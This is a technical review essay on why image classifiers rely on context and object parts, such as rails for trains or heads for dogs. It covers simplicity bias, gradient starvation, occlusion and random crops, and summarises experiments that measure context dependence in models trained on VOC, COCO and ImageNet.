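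In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit stacked on top of a small photograph. One class had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck. Either half was enough, or nearly enough, to tell the classes apart, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. But networks trained on the stacked images used only the digit, and swapping the photographs at random did not change their output.

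A second experiment more closely resembles the rails example. One input separated the classes with a single cut but predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each of the others needed six cuts and was always correct. The networks relied entirely on the simple input and got about 95% on new data, and a wide search over learning rates and other settings didn't help. They could learn the harder inputs, since they reached 100% once the simple one was removed. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues later defined the bias more generally and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

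Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because both inputs in the two-input example are equally simple. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Simplicity is one source of availability, and size is another.

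One experiment tested the effect of size using images of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class. When both colours were right 90% of the time, a standard ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape. When the availability ratio was four to one, it relied more on the larger shape even if that shape's colour was less reliable. On Waterbirds, making the bird larger or removing patches of the background improved accuracy on birds in the wrong setting.

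### Small objects and random crops

This makes a distant train on a wide stretch of track harder to learn than the rails. Global average pooling makes the problem worse, because the gradient for a class weight is proportional to the mean of the feature map. If the train covers 10 of the 196 grid positions and the rails cover 50, with equally strong responses at each position, the rails' mean is five times as large, the same 1 to 0.2 ratio as in the two-input example.

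On this reading, the weights in the table also roughly give the heights of the class activation map. After 100 steps, a position on the rails scores slightly higher than one on the train (2.6 against 2.3), so no cut-off could remove the rails and keep the train. After 10,000 steps, the rails score only 6% as much as the train, and a cut-off at 20% of the maximum would remove them. This later result assumes no memorised exceptions and no trains that are hard to recognise.

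Random crops cause a different problem, because a tag that is right for a photograph can be wrong for a crop of it. To vary the data, training code often cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph and keeps the photograph's tags. Suppose a photograph has a small train at mid-height, a quarter of the way in from the left, and rails filling the lower half. If each crop is half as wide and half as high as the photograph, nearly every crop contains some rails, but only half contain the train. The other half show rails but are still tagged "train".

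These errors can change which prediction is best. Suppose half of the photographs look like this one and the rest have no train, but one in ten of the rest has rails in the same place. Then 30% of all crops show rails without a train: 25% with the tag and 5% without it. The best prediction for bare rails is therefore 0.25/0.30, or 83% "train". A network that learned this would be minimising the loss correctly, so changing the training procedure would not fix it if the loss and the crops stayed the same. A cropped-out train is similar to a hidden one, because context is the only evidence for either.

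Crops don't always do harm. If the train is large, some crops will show a carriage without rails, and the network learns from these that a carriage is enough to identify a train. Crops do the most harm when the object is small and near the edge of the photograph, and the thing it usually appears with extends across the photograph.

### Where the explanations conflict

In all of these accounts, an imbalance between features starts the problem, and the exceptions, such as empty track, could correct it. The accounts differ on why the correction fails.

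Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, a penalty on large scores, to stop one feature from starving another. Puli and colleagues found that the penalty also works in their linear model, where the assumptions behind the original theory don't hold. They argue that it works by evening out the margins. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. On a set of celebrity portraits in which few blond people are men, Pezeshki and colleagues reported that the penalty raised accuracy on the worst group from 40% to 83%. Puli and colleagues tuned ordinary training more carefully and got 73% without the penalty and 81% with it.

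Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that margins aren't the only cause either. They analysed linear networks on clustered data, with most examples in clusters where the shortcut holds, and found that the networks can still prefer the shortcut when a penalty controls the margin. In their analysis, this preference depends on how spread out each cluster is. For example, two clusters might lie at right angles, each at distance 1 from the origin, with 90% and 10% of the data. If the clusters have no spread, a network trained on squared error gives both directions a weight of 1. With a variance of 0.5, the weights are 0.64 and 0.17. Real trains vary a great deal, so this probably applies to them.

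Findings about linear models also appear to conflict. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models had almost no availability bias, that adding a hidden layer introduced it, and that more layers made it worse. Yet the linear model of Puli and colleagues fails badly. The results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues used features that were right at most 90% of the time, so the classes overlapped. The loss then has a definite minimum, and making a feature stronger just makes its weight smaller. When one input is always right, the loss has no such minimum, and the result depends on the path training takes.

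LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) give the most complete theory so far in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their data, the correct label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither is informative alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of cases. They prove that a network with one hidden layer learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and that the shortcut then suppresses learning of the real rule. If exceptions are rare enough, accuracy on them tends to zero, even with enough data to learn the rule if there were no shortcut. This confirms the main idea of gradient starvation without treating the network as linear.

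In simulations where exceptions were a fixed and sufficiently large share of the data, the network learned the real rule around step 500, in different neurons from those that carried the shortcut, and kept both. A simplified calculation for a single neuron gives the rate at which the real rule grows as $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the share of exceptions. The rate is 0.28 if 5% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 if 1% are, so learning the real rule takes about three times as long at 1%.

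That seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, whose networks never learned the harder inputs even though the simple one was wrong 5% of the time. Memorisation may explain the difference. LaBonte and Muthukumar draw fresh examples at every step, so their network can't memorise the exceptions. Shah and colleagues' networks scored between 98% and 99.9% on their training data but only about 95% on new data, so they had evidently memorised most of the exceptions, which then stopped contributing to the gradient. Training on tagged photographs is more like Shah and colleagues' setup, because the network sees the same photographs many times. If 5% of VOC's 544 photographs of trains had no rails, a network would have only 27 to memorise.

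## Why does a visible part come to stand for the whole object, and what does occlusion add?

A network can also get a tag right by responding to one part of the object, even without a misleading correlation in the data. A dog's head, for example, is enough to identify a dog. Suppose a classifier responds to heads and gives a photograph of a whole dog a score of 5. If it also learned to respond to legs, and this raised the score to 6, the loss on that photograph would fall by only 0.004. In a photograph where a sofa hides the head and the score is 0, the same extra point would lower the loss by 0.38, about 90 times as much. Learning to use legs therefore helps mainly on photographs without a visible head, and if these are rare, it reduces the average loss very little. This is another case of gradient starvation, but here both features belong to the object.

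### A part as evidence and a part as an outline

A dog's head is valid evidence of a dog and, unlike rails, remains so when the surroundings change. The mistake is to treat a map of the head as an outline of the whole dog. If the head makes up 15% of the dog's visible pixels, a map that marks exactly the head has an IoU of 0.15, even though the tag is right.

An incomplete outline doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the rest of the object, because the cut-off used to draw it may have removed weaker responses. Lee, Kim and Shim (2022), in *Threshold Matters in WSSS*, used human-drawn outlines to find the best cut-off for each VOC training photograph. The best values varied widely, even among photographs of dogs, and were often far from the single value of 0.15 used for comparison. At that value, some maps covered too much of the image. Lee, Kim and Shim therefore argue that the shared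 cut-off limits these methods, and dispute the common view that partial coverage does.

But the two explanations overlap. If a network responded equally to a dog's head and legs and not at all to the carpet, almost any cut-off would work. Lee, Kim and Shim set two conditions for a good map, one of which is a more even response within the object.

### The information-bottleneck account

In 2021, Lee, Choi and colleagues, in *Reducing Information Bottleneck for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, explained part reliance with information theory. The mutual information $I(X;T)$ measures how much knowing $T$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. Each layer of a network receives the image $X$ only through the layer before it, so information about the image can shrink from layer to layer but never grow:

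$$I(X;T_1) \geq I(X;T_2) \geq \dots \geq I(X;\hat{Y})$$

Here $T_l$ is the output of layer $l$ and $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction. According to the information-bottleneck principle, the best representation for classification is the one that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $Y$ is the label and $\beta$ sets the importance of predicting the label relative to compressing the image. Once $T$ includes the dog's head, adding the legs increases the first term and hardly changes the second, so the best representation leaves them out. Lee, Choi and colleagues argue that most of this loss happens in the final layer, because the sigmoid function there flattens out at both ends.

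They illustrated this with images of handwritten 2s and 8s. In 10% of the images, they added a circle if the digit was a 2 and a square if it was an 8, at a random position. When a shape was present, it identified the class perfectly, but so did the digit, which was in every image. They trained a network with five convolutional layers and a final classification layer, then measured how many pixels in each region had a strong effect on each layer's output. The background lost its influence in the early layers. The digit and the added shape lost theirs gradually until the final layer, where the influence of the added shape almost disappeared.

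To test the explanation on photographs, they briefly retrained a VOC classifier with a loss that has no sigmoid:

$$L = -\sum_c y_c \min(m, z_c)$$

With $m = 600$, this loss keeps pushing up the score of a tagged class at a constant rate until it reaches 600. At a score of 5, the push is about 150 times as strong as with cross-entropy. They retrained the classifier separately for each photograph, for ten steps, averaging only over positions where the map was at or below 40% of its maximum, so that the extra score had to come from regions that had contributed little.

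The resulting maps scored 56.5 mIoU on the VOC training images, compared with 48.8 for ordinary class activation maps. Retraining with the usual sigmoid loss reached only 50.5, while the new loss with ordinary averaging reached 54.8, so most of the improvement seems to come from removing the sigmoid.

These results support the idea that a fading training signal causes part reliance, but "bottleneck" is a misleading name for it. The sigmoid discards no information about the image, because it is one-to-one and the exact score can be recovered from the probability. The gradient does shrink, as Lee, Choi and colleagues also mention, and that is the same cause as in the dog example.

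In the digit experiment, the circle stands for a neglected part of the object, such as a dog's legs, but it isn't part of the digit. It only appears with the digit and predicts the same label, as rails do with trains. A method that strengthens the response to the circle could therefore also strengthen the response to rails.

Lee, Choi and colleagues accept that this can happen. Overall, their maps marked 78.9% of object pixels, up from 66.4%, and 67.3% of the marked pixels were correct, up from 66.0%. IoU rose from 35.3 to 38.8 for boats and from 51.3 to 55.1 for trains. These gains were only about half as large as the average class's, as one would expect if some of the added response fell on water and rails.

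### How little of an image is enough?

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, measured how much of an image a trained classifier needs. They looked for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels $S$ for which $f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$. Here $f_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, $\tau$ is a chosen confidence threshold, and $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by an average value. The search starts from the full image and repeatedly blanks the pixel whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence least.

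On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, the networks needed on average less than 5% of the pixels (5% is about 51 pixels) to reach 99% confidence. Carter and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pixels left by the search in each image and tested networks and people on the result.

| Who classified the images | Pixels available | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained on full images | All | 95.2% |
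| Same | 5% chosen by the search | 94.8% |
| Same | 5% chosen at random | 10.1% |
| ResNet-18 trained on the chosen 5% | 5% chosen by the search | 95.0% |
| ResNet-18 trained on a random 5% | 5% chosen at random | 51.3% |
| Four people | 5% chosen by the search | 19.2% |

People scored about 94% on the full images but only a little above the 10% expected from guessing on the reduced ones, because the remaining pixels rarely formed a recognisable part of anything.

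Carter and colleagues used a faster search for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and a network called Inception v3. The network needed an average of 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and those pixels were often outside the object. They were mostly on the plate and the table for one pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and were in the sky for a traffic light.

These experiments don't establish that a network normally relies on the pixels they identify, because a photograph may contain many sets of pixels that are sufficient for classification. An image that is 95% blank is also unlike anything in ordinary training data. In addition, the search selects pixels for their effect on one particular network. When Carter and colleagues gave the pixels selected for one ResNet-18 to another ResNet-18 trained on the same full images, the second network classified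 only 25.8% of the reduced images correctly.

They argue that the patterns are nevertheless real features of the data, because new networks trained on the chosen pixels reached 95%. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the search used the first network's prediction to choose the pixels, so the choice may reveal the label. Still, the original network classified the reduced images almost as well as the full ones, although they contained little information about where the object was or how far it extended. High accuracy on image-level labels is therefore a poor guide to whether a network has learned an object's extent.

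### Do finer labels make the problem worse?

If networks learn only what they need to separate the classes, the choice of classes should affect what they learn. Telling a dog from a train takes much less detail than telling one breed of dog from another, which might depend on the shape of an ear. Finer labels might therefore produce smaller, more concentrated maps.

Cole, Wilber and colleagues tested this in *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022), using photographs of 500 animal species. They had 138,000 training images with species labels and another 25,000 images with checked bounding boxes for tuning and testing. They replaced each species label with its genus, family, order, class or phylum, and trained a new classifier at each level. To score localisation, they measured how often the box drawn from the map overlapped the true box by at least a set amount, then averaged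 the results over several such thresholds.

Class activation maps scored 60.2 with species labels and up to 5.1 points more with coarser ones. With species labels, the best of five more elaborate localisation methods beat plain class activation maps by only 0.5 points. Coarser labels also needed fewer images, as 50 from each family, 9,200 in total, produced maps as good as those from the full species-labelled set, which is about 15 times larger.

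The improvement did not extend to phylum labels, the coarsest tested. These gave poor localisation, even though the classifiers were excellent at predicting the phylum. The maps broke into scattered pieces, and the response inside the animal's box fell sharply relative to the background. Cole and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had begun to rely on the general scene, such as land or water.

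Coarser labels therefore help, but apparently not for the expected reason. With species labels, the predicted boxes were typically too large, and they came closer to the right size as the labels became coarser. A response concentrated on one part might still produce oversized boxes. The researchers tuned the cut-off on images with known boxes, and a map with a sharp peak on the head would need a low cut-off, which might let in some background. But the response inside the true box also grew relative to the background as labels became coarser, and that measure doesn't depend on a cut-off. At least in these photographs, finer labels seem to have drawn the response away from the animal as a whole, not just towards one part of it.

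### What hidden objects add

When a sofa hides a dog's head in a photograph, the legs become more useful to a classifier. If the sofa hides the whole dog, the classifier can use only the context.

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 photographs, 100 are tagged "train". In 30 of those, a wall or a tunnel hides so much of the train that the classifier can't recognise it. Rails appear in 90% of the tagged photographs, whether or not the train is hidden, and in 2% of the untagged ones.

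| What the photograph shows | Tagged "train" | Not tagged | Share tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recognisable train | 70 | 0 | 100% |
| Rails but no recognisable train | 27 | 18 | 60% |
| Neither | 3 | 882 | 0.3% |

A photograph that shows rails but no recognisable train is therefore labelled "train" with probability 27/45, or 0.6. Unless something else distinguishes a hidden train from empty track, the best possible classifier outputs 0.6 for both. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it tags both as "train". This mislabels the 18 photographs of empty track, but ignoring the rails would mislabel the 27 with a hidden train. Neither more data with the same proportions nor a better training procedure would change this. Without the 30 hidden trains, the probability of "train" for these photographs would be zero.

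The probability can easily shift from one side of one half to the other. It is above one half if there are more than 20 hidden trains, but ten more photographs of empty track would lower it to 27/55, or 0.49.

A class activation map comes from a classifier that adds up evidence, whereas a perfect classifier would use the rails only when it couldn't recognise a train. Suppose the score is a constant plus a contribution from the train and another from the rails. To match the last row of the table, the constant has to be $\ln(3/882) \approx -5.7$. To match the row above, the rails have to raise the score to $\ln(27/18) \approx 0.4$, so they contribute 6.1. They add this amount in every photograph that shows them, including those with the train in plain view. A deep network can learn features that combine the two, such as "rails with no train above them", which would reduce the effect, but the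 loss doesn't require this if the visible trains already have high scores.

When a train is hidden, the photograph's correct tag is still "train", but the correct outline is nearly empty. Apart from any constant, the class score is the average of the map, so a high score requires high values somewhere in the map. In 27 of the photographs, the rails are the obvious place. Dividing each map by its own maximum then hides the classifier's uncertainty, because the strongest evidence in each photograph gets a value of 1, whether it is the rails or a visible train. Up to 27 of the 100 pseudo-masks for trains could therefore consist mostly of rails.

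Multiple-instance learning handles hidden objects poorly. If a photograph is labeled "train" but the train is hidden, the algorithm must still choose a patch to represent the train, so it chooses a patch of something else.

### When one class covers another

Some objects regularly cover part of one particular class of object, as a rider does a horse or plates do a dining table. The covering object hides some of the evidence for the class underneath, but is itself evidence for that class. A wall in front of a train usually only hides the train, because walls appear in front of all sorts of things.

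The tags supply some of the missing information, because photographs of people without horses show that a person isn't a horse. They are less useful for a leg hanging in a stirrup, which rarely appears without a horse, so a classifier can learn to treat both the stirrup and the leg as evidence for "horse". Suppose the horse has 1,000 visible pixels and the rider 500, and 100 pixels of the rider's leg are assigned to the horse instead of the rider. Even if everything else is perfect, the IoU falls to 1,000/1,100, or 0.91, for the horse and to 400/500, or 0.80, for the person.

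The tags do little to correct this mistake. Lee, Kim and Shim allow a pixel to take only the classes tagged in its own photograph, or background. That stops part of a cow from being labelled as horse in a photograph tagged only "cow". But a photograph of a rider is tagged both "person" and "horse", so both classes remain possible for every pixel.

Dining tables raise a different problem, because the correct outline isn't obvious. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation using Out-of-Distribution Data*, tried to stop classifiers from confusing objects with their usual background, such as trains with rails, by adding training photographs that contain none of the target classes. Their appendix compares the results on the VOC validation images with those of AdvCAM, an earlier method that doesn't use the added photographs. IoU for trains rose from 70.9 to 81.3,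 while IoU for dining tables fell from 36.2 to 31.1.

The appendix also presents as failures some photographs in which the new method no longer marks the objects on a table as part of the foreground, so the reference outlines apparently include those objects in the table. If so, a plate is context in the everyday sense but part of the object in the benchmark, and a method that learns to exclude it scores lower. A network cannot learn from image-level tags which convention the annotators followed.

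Another comparison in the appendix suggests that tables are unusually hard to learn from tags. BBAM, a method trained with bounding boxes, scored 85.8 on trains and 62.5 on tables. It beat the new tag-based method by less than 5 points on trains but by more than 31 on tables. A box marks how far the table extends even when dishes cover most of it.

### Recognising partly hidden objects

Whether a train is "too hidden to recognise" depends partly on the classifier. If a better network recognised 20 of the 30 hidden trains in the invented collection, ten would remain unrecognised, nine of them with rails. An image with rails but no recognisable train would then contain a train with probability 9/27, or 0.33, and the best classifier would no longer tag empty track as "train". Better recognition of hidden objects should therefore make context less useful as a substitute.

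Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, compared networks with people on this task. They took 88,000 cropped images of 23 kinds of object, mostly animals, from videos in which objects pass in front of one another. For the human comparison, they selected 552 clear images, with equal numbers of objects fully visible, up to half hidden, and more than half hidden. Twenty people each labelled 200 of these images, and the researchers excluded the two who did worst relative to others on the same images. They trained the networks only on fully visible objects.

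| | Fully visible | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

Swin-B is a transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of an image, and Mixup trains it on blends of two images. It came close to human accuracy at every level. With only 184 images per level, its gap of 2.8 points on the most hidden objects amounts to about five images. The older convolutional networks did much worse, including ResNet-50, which both Lee, Choi and colleagues and Lee, Kim and Shim used to produce their maps.

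CompositionalNet, a network designed specifically to handle occlusion, came last. Networks that were more accurate on fully visible objects generally ranked higher on occluded ones. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that none of the networks had a particular advantage under occlusion, and that the most promising way to improve recognition of occluded objects may be to improve recognition of visible ones.

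The type of obstacle also matters. In a smaller test with artificial obstacles, Swin came close to human accuracy when a solid grey box covered part of the object, but fell well behind when lines or grids covered the same area. The difference was about 9 points at the heaviest level of occlusion, with 70–90% of the object covered. Swin also had more trouble with small scattered squares, up to 4 pixels wide, than with larger ones. It divides an image into 4-by-4-pixel patches, and Kassaw and colleagues suspect that fine patterns disrupt nearly every patch, while a large box leaves many untouched. A train behind a wire fence may therefore be easy for a person to recognise but hard for a network. An annotator would readily tag such a photograph, and the network would have to learn the tag from whatever else it could detect.

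### Is it wrong to use context?

Context has mostly caused mistakes so far, but it can also be the best evidence available. In *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, King, Leeds and colleagues (2025) deliberately used it to identify groceries partly covered by other objects. The ten products were photographed in cupboards, on counters and in a refrigerator in a single home.

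One of their two methods first identifies the type of scene $s$, then multiplies the detector's score for each possible object $o$ by $p(o \mid s)$, the share of objects in such scenes that are of that kind. This context helped more when they trained the detector only on unobstructed products, raising precision and recall on partly hidden ones from 51.1% to 57.4%. When the training images also included partly hidden products, precision and recall rose only from 79.2% to 81.1%.

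Their other method trains a separate detector for each type of scene. With training on partly hidden products, it raised recall from 70.3% to 85.5%. On photographs of outdoor litter, it raised recall from 29.7% to 37.9%, while multiplying by scene frequencies lowered recall slightly, to 28.6%. Cans and cups appear on pavements, sand and grass in similar proportions, so knowing the scene does little to help tell them apart.

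With both methods, the system confused products from different places less often, but when it was wrong it tended to choose another product from the same scene. The multiplication rule has a more serious weakness. Cartons of orange juice made up 21% of the products in the refrigerator and none of those in the cupboard, so if somebody puts a carton in the cupboard, the rule gives "orange juice" a score of zero, however clearly the carton is visible. The experiments couldn't measure how much this matters, because the training and test photographs came from the same home.

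Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, make the case against context. They divide the evidence in an image into $o$, the features that define the class, and $a$, attributes that vary within it, including the context. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p(k \mid o,a) = \frac{p(o \mid k)}{p(o)} \times \frac{p(a \mid k,o)}{p(a \mid o)} \times p(k)$$

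The first and last factors together equal $p(k \mid o)$, the probability based on the object alone. The middle factor, which Tang and colleagues call attribute bias, adjusts for context. In their example, tractors are common in photographs of fields, and a classifier may label a harvester as a tractor because it also has wheels and works in fields. If wheels alone gave "tractor" a probability of 0.2, and a field were four times as common behind wheeled tractors as behind wheeled vehicles in general, the field would raise the probability to 0.8.

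That 0.8 is correct for the collection it came from. But according to Tang and colleagues, the features that define a class stay the same from one collection to another, while the attributes that go with them change. They conclude that a classifier should rely only on the defining features.

Under their formula, context should make no difference when the visible features already settle the class, because then $p(k \mid o) = 1$ and the middle factor is exactly 1. For example, a photograph with a visible train contains a train whether or not it also shows rails. In the invented collection, 30 of the 930 photographs without a recognisable train have the tag, or 3.2%. Rails are 18.6 times as common among those 30 as among all 930, so the chance of the tag when rails are present is 3.2% times 18.6, which gives the 60% from the table. Rails contribute to the best prediction only because some photographs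 contain a hidden train.

Tang and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they claim that classification depends only on the defining features. They exclude corrupted images because, they argue, these have no valid label, but a photograph of a train half hidden behind a wall does have one. The annotator may even have used the rails to identify the train.

Predicting a tag from context becomes an error when the frequencies behind the prediction no longer hold. If the classifier runs on a camera fixed above a railway line, every photograph shows rails. Rails are then equally common with and without a hidden train, so the middle factor should be 1, and a classifier that still applies a factor of 18.6 will report trains on empty track. It is also an error to let context overrule an object in plain view, as with the orange juice in the cupboard, because the object alone is enough to determine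 the tag.

If a train is behind a wall, the rails may justify the tag "train" and suggest where to look, but a model locating the train should still treat the rail pixels as background.

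## How much do trained classifiers depend on context, and how is that measured?

A classifier can score highly on ordinary test photographs without recognising the object, because those photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs and contain the same combinations of things. In a made-up test set of 1,000 photographs, 100 contain a train, and 95 of those show rails. Nine of the other 900 show empty track. A classifier that responds only to rails gets 986 photographs right. So does a classifier that ignores rails, misses five trains and mistakes nine buses for trains. Researchers can tell the two apart only by using photographs that break the usual combination, which they either search for or make by editing.

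### Removing one object at a time

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) trained a VGG-19 classifier on tags for COCO's 80 classes, then removed objects from COCO photographs and recorded how the classifier's scores changed. They cut out each object using COCO's human-drawn outlines, and a separate network filled the hole with plausible background (inpainting). They removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, because large holes were hard to fill.

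Suppose a photograph $I$ shows a keyboard, a monitor and a cup. Write $I-k$ for the photograph with object $k$ removed, and $S_c$ for the classifier's score for class $c$. A keyboard classifier should give its lowest score to the version without the keyboard. Shetty and colleagues count a violation when some version that still has the keyboard scores lower than that:

$$V^{\min}(c) = \frac{\#\{I \text{ containing } c:\ \min_{k \neq c} S_c(I-k) < S_c(I-c)\}}{\#\{I \text{ containing } c\}}$$

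A violation means that removing at least one companion lowers the keyboard score more than removing the keyboard does. A milder version, $V^{\text{mean}}$, replaces the minimum with the average over all companions.

Averaged over classes, $V^{\min}$ was 34% and $V^{\text{mean}}$ was 24%. In one photograph, the keyboard score was 4.67 with the keyboard removed and 1.99 with the keyboard present but the monitors removed. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.88, so the classifier would tag both versions "keyboard".

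Some of the classes that violated the condition most often scored very well on the ordinary test, which usually measures average precision. This measure ranks all test images by their score for a class and is 1 if every image with the object comes before every image without it. Its mean over classes is the mAP. The "mouse" classifier had an average precision of 0.88 but violated the condition in more than 90% of photographs. The classifiers for keyboards, sinks and tennis rackets also had an average precision above 0.8 but violated the condition in more than half of their photographs. Those for zebras, elephants and giraffes had high average precision and few violations. This fits the earlier account of feature strength, since a computer mouse is small and plain and usually sits near a large monitor, while a zebra is easy to recognise by itself.

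The violation score compares the classifier's scores, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier gets a tag wrong. $V^{\min}$ also takes the worst case over all companions, which gives a cluttered photograph more chances to produce a violation than a simple one. The method can only remove objects that someone has outlined. Rails aren't among COCO's 80 classes, so a train classifier that depended entirely on rails could pass.

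### Photographs of lone objects

Shetty and colleagues also tested the classifier on unedited photographs. They divided COCO into images with at least two objects and images with only one, then trained a second classifier on only the images with at least two. They tested both classifiers on each group and on 1,071 images from UnRel, a set of photographs of objects in unusual situations.

The table gives the mAP on each test set, followed by the violation scores. It also includes classifiers trained on edited photographs.

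| Training images | Two or more objects | One object | UnRel | $V^{\min}$ | $V^{\text{mean}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 39,000 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 34% | 24% |
| Same, plus edited images | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 32% | 22% |
| Same, plus edited images and a ranking penalty | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 25% | 14% |
| Only the 30,000 with two or more objects | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 34% | 24% |
| Same, plus edited images | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 31% | 21% |
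| Same, plus edited images and a ranking penalty | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 27% | 15% |

Removing images of lone objects from the training set lowered mAP on lone objects from 0.62 to 0.58 and on UnRel from 0.50 to 0.46. But it also shrank the training set by about a quarter, and mAP fell by 0.02 even on photographs with several objects. Up to half of the drop could therefore come from having less data. Training on a random 30,000 images would have shown how much did.

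Lone objects are also easier to classify overall. Even the classifier trained without any lone objects scored higher on them (0.58) than on objects that appeared with others (0.55), perhaps because lone objects tend to be larger. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore have hidden any harm from missing context.

### Training on edited photographs

If the training photographs rarely show a keyboard without a monitor, inpainting can supply some that do. Shetty and colleagues added photographs with a randomly chosen object removed, and deleted that object's tag. This produced keyboards without monitors, which should still get the tag "keyboard", and monitors without keyboards, which should not. A second version of the method also penalised violations directly, by adding to the loss

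$$\sum_{c}\max\Big[0,\ S_c(I-c) - \min_{k\neq c} S_c(I-k)\Big]$$

With this penalty, violations fell from 95% to 36% for "mouse" and from 58% to 28% for "keyboard". The gains on real photographs were smaller. With the full training set, training on edited images without the penalty gave better results on lone objects and UnRel, although the penalty cut violations much more. A classifier can evidently be trained to commit fewer violations without improving as much on unedited photographs.

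For the classifiers trained without lone objects, the edited images made up for about half of the loss on lone objects and most or all of it on UnRel. However, the researchers needed an outline of every object they removed, so this remedy requires more than tags.

### Usual and unusual company

The lone-object test treats all companions alike. More recent work compares photographs with and without a particular companion, and some of the gaps are large. In *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with added labels for surroundings such as sand and snow. They looked at 20 classes that earlier researchers had chosen because each depended on one companion. Skis, for example, usually appear with a person. The mAP for these classes was 64.8% on photographs with the companion and 24.1% on those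 without it.

These are deliberately chosen bad cases, and average precision probably exaggerates the difference. Suppose a classifier has given 50 false alarms by the time it has found half of the photographs with skis. If there are 100 such photographs, its precision is 50/100, or 50%. If there are only ten, it is 5/55, or 9%, even though the classifier is equally good at ranking skis above everything else. Skis without people are rare, which may explain some of the drop.

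Dividing the average predicted probability with the companion by the average without it avoids that problem, but this ratio, known as a bias score, can improve because the classifier has become worse at recognising skis with people. It can also stay the same when the classifier improves on both kinds of photograph. Liang and colleagues added generated training images that raised average precision with and without the companion, but the bias score improved for only 3 of the 14 classes they examined.

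Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured the effect across many current models. They ranked the possible companions of each COCO class by normalised pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log\big[p(a,b)/(p(a)\,p(b))\big]}{-\log p(a,b)}$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of images containing class $a$ and $p(a,b)$ the share containing both. It is 0 if the classes appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together. For example, if 1% of images contain a toaster, 2% a microwave and 0.5% both, the NPMI is about 0.61. The researchers then compared photographs of each object with companions from the top fifth of its ranking and photographs with companions from the bottom fifth, leaving out any that had both.

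Every model scored 5.4 to 11.0 points lower when objects appeared alongside things they are rarely seen with. A detector built on ResNet-50 lost 9.5 points, and a similar one with a larger transformer lost 5.4. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to depend less on the background, and the two detectors fit that pattern. But the drop did not shrink consistently with scale, and the largest, 11.0 points, was for a model trained on about two billion captioned images.

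Photographs of objects with unusual companions might be harder for other reasons, such as smaller objects. Gairola and colleagues therefore also generated 5,523 artificial scenes with a controlled number and type of companions. They tested DINOv3, a network pretrained on unlabelled images, after training it further to name the COCO classes in an image. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 91 or 92 for objects on their own. The score was 88.6 with four usual companions and 48.0 with four unusual ones, a difference that clutter alone can't explain.

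Faults in the artificial images don't seem to explain the network's drop in accuracy either. On an early version of the scenes, people recognised 98.3% of the main objects when they were shown alone and 97.3% when they were shown with things that never appear alongside them in COCO's training images. The same network's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 67.0%.

The artificial and real tests seem to measure partly different things. Training on images with extra objects pasted in at random reduced the average gap on the artificial scenes from 22.2 points to −0.7, but on real photographs the gap fell only from 5.5 to 4.1. Gairola and colleagues proposed choosing unusual objects to paste, but this added little for DINOv3, with gaps of −0.8 on the artificial scenes and 3.9 on real photographs. Either the real photographs contain dependencies that the artificial scenes miss, or part of the real gap comes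 from harder photographs rather than context.

### Covering the object

Another approach is to hide the object completely and check whether the classifier still names it. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) instead identifies which visual features a network uses for each ImageNet class. For "space bar", a ResNet-50 relied on the surrounding keys, and adding slight noise to them lowered its accuracy on that class by about 46%. Researchers who extended this inspection to all of ImageNet found 15 classes, including skis, snorkels, hockey pucks and dog sleds, for which all five of the most important features they examined belonged to something other than the object.

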